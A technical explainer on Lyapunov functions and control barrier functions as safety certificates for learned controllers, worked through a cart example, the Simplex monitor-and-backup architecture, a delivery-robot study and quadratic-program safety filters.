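# Lyapunov functions as safety certificates for learned controllers, and automatic intervention at the edge of the safe region

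## What is a safe region, and how does a Lyapunov function mark one out?

A Lyapunov function assigns one number to every state a machine can be in. The number is zero at the state where the machine should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it provably falls as the machine moves. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 to prove, without solving a system's equations of motion, that the system settles down. Control engineers also use them as safety certificates. If the number can only fall, a machine that starts below a fixed value stays below it, so the states below that value form a region the machine cannot leave.

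This use matters more now that engineers train many controllers instead of deriving them. A neural network may balance a robot in thousands of trials without anyone being able to prove that it will succeed in the next. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, count reinforcement learning among the methods that often lack formal safety guarantees. They write that the common remedy is a component that sits between the controller and the machine, checks each command, and changes it only when safety requires. A Lyapunov function gives this component a measure of how close the machine is to the edge of its safe region.

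### State, model and controller

The state of a system is the list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that fixes how it will evolve for given inputs. The model is the set of equations taken to describe how the state changes. In general form it reads x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, x' its rate of change and u the input, e.g. the push of a motor. A cart on a straight track is about the simplest case. Its state has two entries, the position x1 and the velocity x2, and its model has two lines:

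x1' = x2
x2' = u

The cart's velocity is the rate of change of its position, and the commanded acceleration is the rate of change of its velocity. Engineers call this system a double integrator. The cart must stay within one metre of the centre of its track, so |x1| ≤ 1, where x1 is its position in metres from the centre.

A controller is a rule that picks the input from the state, u = π(x). It is also called a feedback law because it feeds the measured state back into the machine. Substituting the rule into the model gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, π(x)), in which the present state alone determines the future. A learned controller is a rule obtained by training, usually a neural network, that nobody has proved safe. A backup controller is a simpler rule with a proof that it keeps the system inside a known region. The cart's backup controller is u = -(x1 + 2·x2), which pushes the cart towards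 the centre and brakes in proportion to speed.

Every proof of this kind is about a model of the system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a large deviation invalidates any guarantee based on the model.

### States that break no rule and states that are still safe

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. For the cart, it is the strip |x1| ≤ 1, at any velocity. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues with two aircraft in formation, it is every combination of positions and velocities in which the aircraft are at least 30 metres apart.

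The constraint set includes states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet. But stopping within two feet would take a deceleration of about 167 g, and a car braking at 1 g needs about 100 metres, so no command can prevent the collision.

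A useful definition of safety must therefore account for what the machine can still do. The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which some choice of permitted inputs keeps the constraints satisfied forever. Every set that a known control law keeps safe lies inside it, as *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) notes. For a vehicle heading towards a limit, the kernel is easy to work out because the best response is to brake as hard as possible. For the double integrator, *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows that adding the minimum stopping distance corrects a rule based on position alone, which fails because a vehicle at the limit with any forward speed will cross it.

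A safe region must be forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside for all later time. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant. This is a property of the closed loop, so a set can be forward invariant under one controller but not under another. An engineer looks for a forward invariant set that lies wholly inside the constraint set.

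### The Lyapunov conditions

To establish invariance by simulation, one would have to follow infinitely many trajectories for ever. A Lyapunov function replaces this with an inequality at each state. Put the target state at x = 0. In continuous time, the conditions on a smooth function V over a region around the target are:

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state
V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state other than 0

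Here f is the closed loop, ∇V is the gradient of V (its slopes along each coordinate), and V' is the rate at which V changes along the motion. The model gives the direction of motion at each state, so we can compute V' there without knowing where the trajectory goes next.

The standard intuition for a Lyapunov function comes from energy. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, starts with a pendulum with friction, whose total energy changes at the rate -b times the square of its angular velocity, where b is the friction coefficient. Friction can only remove energy, so we can conclude that the pendulum ends up hanging still without having a formula for its swing. A Lyapunov function V generalises this idea to systems where no physical energy can be used this way. The University of Washington course chapter *Control certificate functions* explains that V is called a "certificate" because,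 although it is hard to find, its existence is the evidence once someone has found it.

A sublevel set, which consists of all states where V is at most some number c, is invariant if V' is negative throughout it except at the target. To prove this, suppose a trajectory starts inside the set and is outside at some later time. Since V changes continuously along the trajectory, there is a last moment before that time when V equals c, and V stays above c between those two times. But at that last moment the state is still in the set, so V' is negative and V must drop below c immediately afterwards. This is a contradiction, so no trajectory leaves the set.

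*Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) states the condition for the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the target, and requires that piece to be closed and bounded so that a trajectory cannot run off to infinity while V keeps falling. The inequality also has to hold on the whole piece, which limits how high the level can be. Tedrake's example is the one-dimensional system x' = -x + x³ with V = ½·x². The derivative is V' = -x² + x⁴, which is negative only while |x| is below 1 (and x is not 0), so any level below ½ works and none above it does. This limit is exact because the states between -1 and 1 are also the region of attraction, i.e. all the states from which the system returns to its target. From states beyond them, the system moves away from the target.

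Controllers run on computers, which act in steps, so many proofs use a model of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). A difference then takes the place of the derivative. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

V(x(t+1)) - V(x(t)) ≤ -κ · V(x(t))

for a fixed κ > 0, so that V shrinks by at least a set fraction at each step. If V is below a level ρ now, it is below ρ at the next step. There is a complication here that continuous time does not have, because the state jumps. Yang and colleagues check the inequality only inside a box around the target, and part of the sublevel set may stick out of the box. A single step could land in that part, where nobody has checked anything. They therefore add the condition that the next state must also lie in the box, and with both conditions the part of the sublevel set inside the box is invariant.

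### Why stability and safety differ

A stable system can still be unsafe, because stability concerns where the system ends up and not what it does on the way. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 separated safety properties of programs (nothing bad happens) from what he called liveness (something good eventually happens). They class convergence to a target as liveness and invariance as safety.

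The cart shows that settling at the centre and staying within the limit are separate properties. Suppose that its motor could deliver any acceleration, and that the backup controller takes over when the cart is at 0.9 and moving outwards at 1 metre per second. The closed loop is stable and the cart returns to the centre, but it first overshoots to about 1.12, well past the limit. If the rule u = -x1 replaces the backup controller and the cart starts at rest from 0.3, it moves back and forth between -0.3 and 0.3 forever, without settling or coming near the limit.

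So calling a controller "stable" says little about safety unless the claim also specifies the starting states and whether the path from them stays within the constraints. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI for robots and other machines, similarly says that every stability claim should state its domain, its assumptions and the sense of convergence meant. Technical work on safe sets can also confuse convergence with constraint satisfaction. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the states from which a robot can reach a resting point are not generally the same as those from which it can respect its limits forever, although the algorithm the paper builds on assumes that they are.

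A Lyapunov function proves both properties at once, which is more than safety requires. Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s, in a theorem that Ames and colleagues restate, that a set with a smooth edge is invariant exactly when the motion at the edge never points outwards, so motion in the interior doesn't matter. The Lyapunov conditions also constrain the interior and make every smaller sublevel set invariant, which Ames and colleagues call overly restrictive. These extra constraints are useful for a backup controller because they ensure that it moves the machine away from the edge after an intervention. But they hinder a learned controller that has a task to do, and barrier functions are designed to avoid this.

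### The cart's certified region

For a linear closed loop there is a recipe for V. Under the backup controller the cart obeys x' = Ax, where the matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (-1, -2). Tedrake gives the general result: if such a system is stable, then for any positive definite matrix Q the equation

PA + AᵀP = -Q

has a positive definite solution P, and V = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function with V' = -xᵀQx. (A symmetric matrix is positive definite if this kind of expression is positive for every x other than zero.) Take Q to be the identity matrix. The equation then splits into three, one for each distinct entry of P:

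-2·p12 = -1
2·p12 - 4·p22 = -1
p11 - 2·p12 - p22 = 0

They give p12 = 0.5, p22 = 0.5 and p11 = 1.5, hence

V = 1.5·x1² + x1·x2 + 0.5·x2²

The derivative can be confirmed by hand. The slopes of V are 3·x1 + x2 and x1 + x2, so

V' = (3·x1 + x2)·x2 - (x1 + x2)·(x1 + 2·x2) = -(x1² + x2²)

This is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre.

We still have to choose the level c, and a larger c gives a larger region. V can also be written as x1² + ½·(x1 + x2)², so any state with V ≤ c has |x1| ≤ √c. The position limit alone therefore allows c = 1. But the largest acceleration that the backup controller commands in the sublevel set is 3·√c, or 3 metres per second squared at c = 1. It reaches this maximum at x1 = -1/3 and x2 = 5/3, where the cart is moving towards the centre much too fast.

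If the motor could deliver only 1.5, the cart would brake less than the backup controller commands in part of the region, and the formula for V' would no longer hold there. Keeping the largest command at 1.5 requires lowering the level to c = 0.25. This smaller sublevel set is the certified region, meaning that it is proved to be forward invariant and to lie inside the constraint set. It is a tilted ellipse that reaches positions up to 0.5 and speeds up to about 0.87.

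### How much of the safe region the certificate misses

With the same motor, the cart's stopping distance is x2²/3. A cart moving right can stay on the permitted track if x2 ≤ √(3·(1 - x1)), and the mirrored condition applies to a cart moving left. The states that meet these conditions form the viability kernel, which has an area of about 6.53 in the plane of position and velocity. The certified ellipse has an area of 0.25·π/√0.5, or about 1.11, so the certificate covers about 17% of the states from which braking can still avoid a violation.

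| Position and velocity | V | Distance needed to stop | Distance left | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.8 | certified |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.0 | can still stop, but not certified |
| 0.9 and 1 | 2.62 | 0.33 | 0.1 | violation unavoidable |

The region misses 83% of the kernel, mostly because the level of 0.25 was chosen to simplify the proof by keeping the backup controller's command within the motor's limit. If the motor instead clips the command at 1.5, and V' is worked out for the clipped command, V' stays negative up to a level of about 0.96 and the region grows to about 65% of the kernel. The region still misses the rest because an ellipse fits badly into the kernel's pointed shape and because the backup controller brakes more gently than it could. From here on, the cart example uses the level of 0.25, since the simple formula for V' holds everywhere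 inside it.

Published examples show the same pattern. Hobbs and colleagues build an ellipse for a cart of this kind, with position and velocity both limited to 1, and call it conservative. They say such methods may greatly underestimate the largest safe set in complex systems with many state variables. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the kernel of a double integrator numerically and finds that a method based on an energy-like function recovers a smaller set. In a two-dimensional example from Yang and colleagues, a square is invariant, but earlier methods could certify only the circle inside it, which covers about 79% of its area.

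A certified region that is too small still excludes every state from which failure is unavoidable, but it causes unnecessary interventions. In the table, the cart that passes the centre at 1 metre per second has three times the room it needs to stop, yet a monitor that relies only on the certified region would already have interrupted it. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) states formally that, for a system with a fixed control law, the largest invariant subset of the collision-free states contains all the others, so a filter built on it intervenes least.

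Engineers would use the kernel if they could compute it, but according to Kim and colleagues, the standard rigorous method, reachability analysis, requires too much computation to run in real time for nonlinear systems with many state variables. Some designs instead start from the small region and enlarge it. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same cart, with an acceleration limit of 1, and starts from a small sublevel set of a quadratic function. It then adds every state from which the backup controller brings the cart into that set after two seconds without breaking the position limit on the way.

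### Two uses of a certificate

A certificate like the cart's covers only the backup controller. The inequality V' < 0 was derived for u = -(x1 + 2·x2), and any other rule would need a new calculation. The certificate can still protect a machine run by a learned controller if a monitor computes V while that controller is running and switches to the backup controller when V reaches a trigger level somewhat below 0.25. Until then, V may rise and fall freely. For example, the swinging rule u = -x1 moves V back and forth between about 0.03 and 0.15, so it would never cause an intervention if the trigger level were above that range.

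This arrangement works with any learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantee of a verified mechanism of this type holds whatever primary controller the designer chooses. The proof does not get harder as that controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after an update. Hobbs and colleagues still think the designer needs some confidence in the primary controller to begin with, which the mechanism can add to but not replace.

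The other use puts the learned controller inside the proof. The closed loop now contains the neural network π, and for the cart the condition becomes

(3·x1 + x2)·x2 + (x1 + x2)·π(x) < 0

at every state of the region other than the target. At the centre of the track with a speed of 0.5, for example, the network has to brake harder than 0.5. The swinging rule outputs zero there and fails, although it is perfectly safe when a monitor stands behind it. A network that passes at every state needs no backup controller, as far as the model is right, and it comes with a proof of convergence as well.

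*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the idea of learning V jointly with the controller, one of several methods for finding V. Yang and colleagues extended the method to machines whose sensors measure only part of the state. A second network estimates the rest, so their certificate has to cover that network too, and the state in the proof includes the estimation error. One of their examples is a pendulum that has a weak motor and measures only its own angle. A proof for a learned controller holds only for one set of network weights. Retraining changes π, so someone has to prove the inequality again for the new network.

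## When does the monitor take control from the learned controller?

Engineers call the arrangement with a monitor and a backup controller the Simplex architecture. The learned controller runs the machine in normal operation, while the backup controller stands by with its certified region. At fixed intervals the monitor applies one of two rules: a switching rule for handing the machine to the backup controller, or a return rule for handing it back. One interval runs as follows:

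1. The monitor reads the state, and the learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out whether the machine would still be in the certified region at the next check if it carried out this command.
3. If it would, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it might not, the backup controller takes over at once.
5. While the backup controller is in charge, the monitor applies the return rule at each check.

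When the backup controller takes over, the machine is still in the certified region, because otherwise the monitor would have blocked the previous command. The backup controller's proof therefore applies, whichever learned controller was running. But every component other than the learned controller must work correctly. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) assumes that software failures occur only in the high-performance controller and requires full verification of everything else, including the switching logic.

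### How an ellipsoid became the switching test

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that factories and armed forces could replace control software while it was running. They did not develop it for learned controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose manager refused an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

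The usual protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues point out that this does not help with upgrades. If only a minority of the computers get the new program, the others outvote it, and if the majority get it and it has a bug, the system fails. In their design, a new controller may act differently from the old one as long as the machine stays within set limits, and a trusted safety controller can take over if the machine leaves them. For one demonstration, they balanced an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and invited the audience to rewrite the control program as it ran. Audience members could add any bugs they liked, and their changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

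The 1995 design measured the safety margin as the shortest distance between normal operating states and states that cause damage. It did not yet use a Lyapunov function, and we can't determine from a distance whether the backup controller can bring the machine back from a given state. Seto and colleagues developed a method that can determine this. *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) describes how it takes a linear model with a limited motor and solves a set of matrix inequalities. The solution contains both the backup controller's feedback law and an ellipsoid of states from which that law is sure to recover. The complex controller stays in charge while the state is well within the ellipsoid, and the backup controller takes over when the state is about to leave.

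The slide deck *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid* (2014) credits this to a 1999 report by Seto and Sha on the inverted pendulum and writes the test as xᵀPx < 1, with P scaled so that the edge has the value 1. Dividing the cart's V by its edge value of 0.25 gives the same form:

6·x1² + 4·x1·x2 + 2·x2² < 1

A monitor can evaluate this with a handful of multiplications, even on a very cheap processor. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, extended the architecture beyond pendulums to a plasma process that deposits thin films on semiconductor wafers. Sha restated the idea more generally in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features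 of the other. The second algorithm can be a neural network, just as it can be an untested software upgrade.

### How far below the edge must the trigger be?

"Well within the ellipsoid" has to become a number. Between two checks the monitor is blind, and V may rise. The trigger level is therefore the edge value minus the most that V can grow before the next check:

trigger level = edge value - (largest V') × (time between checks)

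For the cart, V' under an arbitrary command u is

V' = (3·x1 + x2)·x2 + (x1 + x2)·u

The motor limits u to between -1.5 and 1.5, whatever the network outputs. With that limit, V' stays below 1.59 per second everywhere in the region V ≤ 0.25. The worst case is a cart just past the centre that moves outwards at about 0.65 metres per second while the learned controller accelerates it outwards at full power. This gives

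checks every 10 ms: 0.25 - 1.59 × 0.01 ≈ 0.234
checks every 100 ms: 0.25 - 1.59 × 0.1 = 0.091

The bound on V' holds only inside the region, but it is needed only there. Before the cart could leave, V would have to rise from the trigger level to 0.25. The cart is still inside the region during that rise, so the bound applies and the rise takes at least one full interval, by which time the monitor has checked again.

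The area of the ellipse is proportional to the level, so checks every 10 ms leave the learned controller 94% of the certified area, and checks every 100 ms leave it 36%. The certified region covers only 17% of the states from which the cart can still avoid a violation, so with the slower checks the learned controller is allowed to operate in about 6% of those states.

A delay between the check and the backup controller's first command uses up margin in the same way. If the takeover needs 20 ms, V can rise for 30 ms instead of 10, and the trigger drops to about 0.202. The learned controller can cause such a delay when it shares a processor with the monitor, for example if a bug makes it use more computing time than planned. Sha and colleagues saw this problem in 1995. One of their two remedies gives the safety controller higher priority than the application, so that a runaway program cannot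 delay it.

### Why the command matters as well as the state

A state inside the certified region is safe only if the backup controller acts from there. If the learned controller keeps control until the next check, the outcome depends on its command. For example, a cart at the centre moving outwards at 0.6 metres per second has a V of 0.18, and the monitor checks it every 100 ms. If the learned controller brakes at 0.6 metres per second squared, V is still about 0.18 at the next check. If it accelerates outwards at 1.5 metres per second squared, V is about 0.34, and the cart has left the certified region between two checks.

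A monitor that uses only the state must be set for the second command every time. The trigger of 0.091 is set this way, so it would take control from this cart even while the learned controller was braking. A monitor that also reads the command can use the model to predict the next state and intervene only in the second case. With checks every 10 ms, assuming the worst case gives up only 6% of the area, so the simpler test is nearly as good. Prediction helps more when checks are less frequent, but it makes each decision depend on the model's accuracy.

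### When does the learned controller get the machine back?

If the monitor returns control as soon as V falls below the trigger level, the two controllers can alternate rapidly when the learned controller's task lies near or beyond the edge of the certified region. Suppose the task is to park the cart 0.42 metres from the centre. That position is still 0.58 metres from the end of the permitted track, but V at rest there is 0.265, just outside the certified region. The learned controller drives the cart outwards until V passes the trigger level of 0.234, then the backup controller takes over and pushes it back. If V is below 0.234 at the next check, the learned controller resumes and drives outwards again. With checks every 10 ms, this cycle can repeat up to 50 times a second, with the motor reversing each time.

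A gap between the trigger level and a lower return level limits how often the monitor intervenes. If the return level is 0.117, half the trigger level, the backup controller must halve V before the learned controller resumes. Under the backup controller, V' = -(x1² + x2²), so V falls at a relative rate of between 0.59 and 3.41 per second, and halving it takes between 0.20 and 1.2 seconds. Under the learned controller, V' is below 1.59, so V takes at least 0.07 seconds to rise from 0.117 to 0.234 again. A full cycle therefore lasts at least 0.27 seconds, which limits the monitor to at most about four interventions a second.

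A wider gap between the trigger level and the return level means fewer but longer interventions. If the return level is a tenth of the trigger level, the backup controller might keep control of the cart for almost four seconds. The learned controller cannot finish this task with any gap, because the cart cannot come to rest at 0.42 metres without leaving the certified region.

Another remedy is to require a minimum time between switches. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) keeps each newly chosen backup controller active for at least two sampling steps. This rules out infinitely many switches in a finite time, but two steps can be very short. A gap in V has the advantage of leaving the machine measurably further from the edge when the learned controller resumes.

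### The cost of switching too early

A monitor can always keep the system safe simply by leaving the backup controller in charge forever. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) therefore sets two requirements. The monitor must keep the system out of unsafe states, and it should use the complex controller as much as possible. Every needless intervention puts a usually slower or less capable controller in charge, which can make the task impossible, as with the parked cart.

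A monitor can intervene less often if it does more computation while the machine runs. Chen and Sankaranarayanan replace the fixed ellipsoid with a check at each step of whether any permitted sequence of commands could keep the system safe over a short horizon, whatever disturbances occur. This also works with controllers too opaque to analyse. They acknowledge that the check proves only that a safe sequence exists, and that the controller in use may not find it.

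Another way is to have several backup controllers. A state is recoverable if any one of them can recover from it, so the learned controller may operate anywhere in the union of their recoverable regions. Wang and colleagues extend their safety envelope this way. The monitor must then also choose which backup controller takes over and whether to switch to another during recovery.

### Several backup controllers on a delivery robot

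Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a monitor of this kind for a wheeled robot that follows a path, as a parcel robot would on a pavement. The robot must stay within 1 metre of the path. Its state consists of its sideways distance from the path and its error in heading. The backup controllers steer towards a point further along the path. Jäger and colleagues tested 24 settings of this steering rule and kept two, with target speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The slower setting has the larger region of attraction.

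They compute each region before the robot drives, in two stages. The first stage solves the same matrix equation that produced V for the cart and finds the largest ellipsoid in which the backup controller provably converges for every path curvature considered. The second stage divides the surrounding state space into cells. For each cell, a program encloses all the trajectories that start there and accepts the cell if they stay within 1 metre of the path and enter the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds. It splits the cells that fail and tests the smaller cells. The resulting region can have any shape, which avoids much of the loss from fitting an ellipse. The computation took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop.

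The region also depends on how sharply the path bends, so the second stage runs separately for each narrow range of curvature. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and intersects only the regions for curvatures it may meet during a recovery. This intersection is at least as large as a single region that must hold for all curvatures. Most of the computation is done before driving, and the decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a control period of 50 ms.

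At each step the monitor predicts the state the proposed command would put the robot in. If that state lies in some backup controller's region, the monitor lets the command through and stores that backup controller. Otherwise, the stored backup controller takes over. During a recovery the monitor may switch to a faster backup controller once the robot is heading towards the path and its predicted state lies in that controller's region. The learned controller resumes when V is at most α times its value at the edge of the first-stage ellipsoid, with α between 0 and 1.

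The fault tests reverse the steering command, so the robot turns away from the path instead of towards it. Most of them use an ordinary steering rule in place of the learned controller. Jäger and colleagues first simulated the same equations that the proof uses, in four sets of 1,000 runs. The monitor needed to look only one step ahead, and the largest deviation from the path was 0.98 metres. Adding the second backup controller brought a modest gain. At the higher speed, the monitor intervened when the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.39 metres with the fast backup controller alone.

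The real robot was much harder to keep on the path. It drove circles of three different curvatures while the experimenters injected faults at random. The table gives the largest deviation from the path over all three circles and, in brackets, how many interventions ended in a violation of the 1-metre limit.

| Steps looked ahead | Slow backup only | Fast backup only | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
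| 1 (0.05 s) | 11.44 m (10 of 16) | 9.46 m (9 of 20) | 10.82 m (8 of 12) |
| 5 (0.25 s) | 1.69 m (13 of 24) | 2.31 m (14 of 18) | 1.96 m (9 of 16) |
| 10 (0.5 s) | 0.94 m (0 of 41) | 0.94 m (0 of 45) | 1.11 m (3 of 43) |
| 15 (0.75 s) | 0.57 m (0 of 25) | 0.68 m (0 of 21) | 0.58 m (0 of 24) |

The model leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the robot needs more room to recover than the proof allows for. Looking further ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier, much as a lower trigger level does for the cart. But the 15 steps were chosen by trial and error, and the proof doesn't cover that choice. The study's abstract reports that the architecture maintains safety under fault injection, but on the real robot, 15 steps was the only setting at which every configuration stayed safe. At 10 steps, the violations came from the version with two backup controllers, when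 the monitor switched directly to the fast one during a recovery. Using two backup controllers was meant to give the learned controller more room, but it also used up some of the margin.

In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, Jäger and colleagues also varied α between 0.8 and 1 and found no systematic effect. They attribute this to the ellipsoid lying well inside the region that triggers an intervention, so α only slightly widens an existing gap between the two boundaries.

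Finally, Jäger and colleagues tested a neural network trained to imitate a person steering the robot. It drove an urban test track three times with both backup controllers and a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second, excluding interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to breaks in the path. These runs suggest that the monitor mostly leaves a competent controller alone. They are weaker evidence of safety than the tests with injected faults, because the network seldom came near the limit.

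### Backup controllers for several sampling rates

Frequent checks and commands use processor time, which many programs may share in a car or aircraft. Adhikary and Dey therefore design a family of backup controllers for one machine, each for a different sampling period. For each period, they solve for a feedback law and a quadratic V together. A deadline for recovery determines the fraction by which V must fall at each step, and the safe region is the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits on the state.

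When the state leaves the range where the primary controller normally works, the monitor picks the backup controller with the largest guaranteed fall in V from those whose ellipsoids contain the state. If the processor is over its budget and the state is already moving away from the limits, the monitor chooses only among those that run less often. For a model of an aircraft's pitching motion with four state variables, a deadline of 2.5 seconds allowed nine different sampling periods, from 20 to 300 ms, while a deadline of 1 second allowed only five, up to 120 ms. In one simulated recovery, the monitor started with a period of 240 ms, went to 300 ms when the budget shrank and then to 60 ms when it grew again, and the aircraft returned to its normal range within the 2.5 seconds. Adhikary and Dey tested the method only in simulation and on linearised models, so it is still untested under the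 kind of mismatch that made the delivery robot miss its limit.

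## How can a filter correct a command instead of replacing the controller?

Once a switch acts, it overrides the learned controller completely, even if a slightly gentler command would have been safe. A safety filter instead selects the safe command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. It uses a barrier function to separate safe commands from unsafe ones at the present state.

### The barrier condition

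A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Subtracting a Lyapunov function from its edge value gives one, so for the cart h = 0.25 - V. The filter permits a command only if

h' ≥ -α·h

where h' is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all.

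To see why h stays non-negative, multiply it by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)·(h' + α·h). The condition keeps this rate at or above zero, so the product never drops below its starting value, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(-αt)

The right-hand side is never negative for a machine that starts inside the region. With α = 2, h takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve, and with α = 10, at least 0.07 seconds.

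Earlier barrier methods required h' ≥ 0 everywhere, which restricts the interior as the Lyapunov conditions do and would forbid the cart's harmless swing between -0.3 and 0.3. Under the looser condition with α = 2, the filter leaves that swing unchanged. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that a closed and bounded region described by a smooth h is forward invariant exactly when h meets such a condition, if we allow any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of α·h.

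### Finding the closest permitted command

At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem, in which u_L is the learned controller's command:

minimise |u - u_L|²
subject to h' ≥ -α·h and the limits of the motor

The problem is quick to solve if the model has the form x' = f(x) + g(x)·u, where the input enters linearly even though the state may not. Then h' is also linear in u, so the condition divides the possible commands along a flat boundary. If the proposed command is on the wrong side, the filter changes it to the nearest permitted command. This is a quadratic program with a single best solution, which standard solvers find reliably. With one condition and no motor limits, the solution is a short formula. Ames and colleagues report that controllers based on quadratic programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

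In a discrete-time model, the filter must compare h at the next state with h now, and the next value of h need not be linear in u. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the problem stays convex, and therefore easy to solve, when the dynamics are linear and h is concave, like the cart's. Otherwise the problem may be non-convex, though small.

For the cart,

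h' = -(3·x1 + x2)·x2 - (x1 + x2)·u

Suppose the cart is 0.3 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.2 metres per second. V is 0.215, so h is 0.035, and h' = -0.22 - 0.5·u. The condition becomes

u ≤ 0.07·α - 0.44

The learned controller asks for u = 1, an acceleration towards the end of the track.

| Rule | Command sent | h' |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with 10 ms checks | 1.00 | -0.72 |
| Filter with α = 10 | 0.26 | -0.35 |
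| Filter with α = 2 | -0.30 | -0.07 |
| Backup controller | -0.70 | +0.13 |

The switch does nothing yet, because V is below its trigger level of 0.234. If the learned controller keeps commanding 1, the switch acts at the third check, 30 ms later, and brakes at about 0.77. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. With α = 10, it still lets the cart accelerate outwards, but more slowly.

The filter also works better than the switch for parking at 0.42 metres, a task that made the switch alternate between controllers. The filter lets the cart approach the edge more and more slowly until it stops at about 0.41 metres, 1.2 centimetres short of its target.

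### Choosing α

The smaller α is, the earlier and more gradually the filter intervenes. With a very large α, it acts abruptly and only in a thin layer along the edge, much like a switch. The drawback of a small α is that the filter may correct a command that would never have taken the machine out of the region. The filter has no access to the learned controller's future commands, so it can't allow for braking that would have come 50 ms later.

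The time between commands sets an upper limit on α. The filter satisfies the inequality when it solves its problem, but the motor then applies the same command until the next step. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) therefore requires α to be less than 1 divided by the length of the step, which is 100 for steps of 10 ms and 10 for steps of 100 ms. If the cart's motor holds the command of 0.26 for 100 ms, V rises to 0.253 and the cart leaves the certified region. After 10 ms, V is only 0.219. Even below the limit, the calculation ignores the curvature of h during the step, so practical filters usually add a small margin.

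### Why the cart's filter always finds a command

The proof that h stays non-negative assumes that the filter can find a permitted command at every step. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require that the filter's condition make the region invariant and that, at every state in the region, some command within the actuator limits satisfy the condition.

A barrier built from the backup controller's Lyapunov function automatically has the second property. Under the backup controller, h' = x1² + x2², which is never negative, while -α·h is never positive inside the region. The backup command therefore always meets the condition, and it stays within the motor limit throughout the certified region. The filter may choose another command, but it always has the backup command available. Where x1 + x2 = 0, the command has no effect on h', but h' equals 2·x1² there, so every command is permitted.

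This argument works for any region that some controller is known to keep invariant. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) constructs the barrier from such a region, preserves the region's exact shape, and lets the designer tune how early the filter acts.

### Barriers that leave no permitted command

An h written directly from the safety rule can fail because the command does not affect its rate of change. For the right-hand end of the track, the rule gives h = 1 - x1, the remaining distance. Its rate of change is -x2, which does not contain u, so if the cart is moving too fast, no command satisfies the condition at that moment.

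Including the velocity in h makes h' depend on u. Take h = 2·(1 - x1) - x2, which lets the cart move at up to twice the remaining distance per second. Then h' = -2·x2 - u. At the centre, with a speed of 2 metres per second, h is zero and the condition requires u ≤ -4, but the motor can deliver only -1.5. The cart needs 1.33 metres to stop and has 1 metre left, so the designer's region h ≥ 0 includes states from which a violation is unavoidable.

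Ames and colleagues met the same problem in adaptive cruise control. Their first barrier required the distance to the car in front, in metres, to be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. Suppose a car is exactly at that minimum distance, travelling at 22 metres per second behind a car travelling at 10. Ignoring drag, the barrier condition requires it to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, whether or not its brakes or the road allow this. In their simulation, the filter kept the distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. They then derived two barriers that take the braking limit into account. One is simple and cautious, and the other gives the largest possible safe region if rolling resistance is ignored.

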